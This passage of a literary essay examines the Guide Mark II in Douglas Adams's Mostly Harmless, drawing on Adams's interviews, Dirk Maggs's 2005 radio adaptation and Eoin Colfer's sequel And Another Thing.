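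Adams's regret about blowing up the Earth at the start of the series is better evidence for this reading than his mood. He also told Coston that destroying the planet had seemed a grand gesture but left him without a reference point, and that his attempts to bring it back "never quite" worked. The returning Earth is also a problem for the Vogon captain, who has demolished it but cannot tick his box while it keeps coming back. Adams put those Earths there because he missed having the planet, and the Guide Mark II gets rid of them for both author and captain.

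The machine's method is also a novelist's method. An author who knows the ending can go back and add whatever events are needed to cause it. A stereo gets changed, a parcel goes to the wrong person, and five people who have every reason to be elsewhere turn up in one club. In most novels these coincidences would look like cheating, but here the characters complain about them and the machine gives Adams an excuse for them. The essay at The Solute explicitly compares Adams to the Vogons, since both weave a complicated plot to destroy characters whom readers love.

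Adams didn't claim to have planned the ending so neatly. He told Parr that he had enjoyed going back to see whether he could tie up his loose ends, and then woke in the night, sweating, because he had forgotten to kill everyone. So he got hold of as many characters as he could, "knotted them up, and killed them". Taken literally, this would make the deaths an afterthought, and the machine, which gets two chapters of explanation, could hardly have existed just to cause them. But he was joking with an interviewer, and the book itself looks more deliberate. Stavro's club comes up in chapter 4, long before anyone has a reason to go there, and its name solves a puzzle that Adams had set in the third novel, ten years earlier.

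Adams's miserable year explains why the book is bleak, but not why he ended it with a talking bird that has a theory of perception. He could have used a fleet of ships to destroy the Earth again, as he had in the first novel. He also told Parr that he had meant Random to be the main character, which would have put the machine's most important user at the centre of the story. So the machine probably began as more than a convenient way to end the book, even if it ended up as one.

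In the same interview, Adams compared writing a novel to shopping for a recipe with a supermarket trolley that has "three wheels and some strange alien intent". It pulls you away from where you want to go, and you have to cook whatever you end up with. Although he was talking about writing, this is the closest he comes in either interview to describing what the Guide Mark II does to people. In chapter 4, Tricia has almost the same thought about living according to a plan.

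### The radio version and the sequel

Other writers who have since used the machine have had to decide what it was for. Dirk Maggs adapted the novel for BBC radio in 2005, with Rula Lenska as the Voice of the Bird, which is a light tenor in the novel. In Earl Green's summary of one episode for theLogBook, Ford learns from his cousin Zaphod Beeblebrox that anyone who works for the Guide now works for the Vogons, "whether they realize it or not". The Vogons want the Earth gone in every probability and are using the Guide's knowledge together with a portable Total Perspective Vortex.

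The Vortex, which comes from the second novel, destroys people's minds by showing them the whole of creation and their place in it. More or less the same thing would happen to a person without the filters that InfiniDim left out of the bird. Giving the Vogons a separate weapon makes the machine less mysterious, because it becomes a source of intelligence for an operation with a clear commander. The question that Ford never gets answered in the novel also has an answer early on.

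Maggs also added a happy ending. The Earth is still destroyed, but the Babel fish, the small translating fish that the characters carry in their ears, turn out to share the dolphins' ability to travel through possibilities. At the last moment they take everyone to the Restaurant at the End of the Universe, where Fenchurch has been waiting for Arthur. A machine that perceives every possible universe should have foreseen this escape. Either it perceives less than it told Random, or its task was only to destroy the planet and it did not care who escaped. The second explanation fits a demolition order, but it is harder to square with the extra endings on the CD release. In one of them, Arthur and Fenchurch are on an alternate Earth, facing Mr Prosser, the council official who wanted to knock down Arthur's house. If that Earth still exists, the order was unfinished when the captain marked it complete.

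Eoin Colfer's sequel *And Another Thing...* (2009), which Adams's widow commissioned, changes the machine more. In Colfer's version, the bird saves the main characters at the point where *Mostly Harmless* ends by keeping them in artificial lives, or constructs. The reprieve is temporary, and they return to the club with the Earth about to be destroyed before Zaphod gets them away.

This is hard to reconcile with the captain's hope of being rid of the people as well as the planet. Colfer's bird could be loyal to its users, in which case Random was right about it and Ford was wrong. But Colfer's plot suggests another possibility. His Vogons hunt the surviving humans to a colony on the planet Nano and are about to destroy it when the captain's son points out that the orders cover Earthlings, whereas these people are now Nanites and taxpayers. The captain accepts this. A machine that interpreted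 its orders that narrowly could destroy every Earth and keep Arthur on a beach without disobeying anyone.
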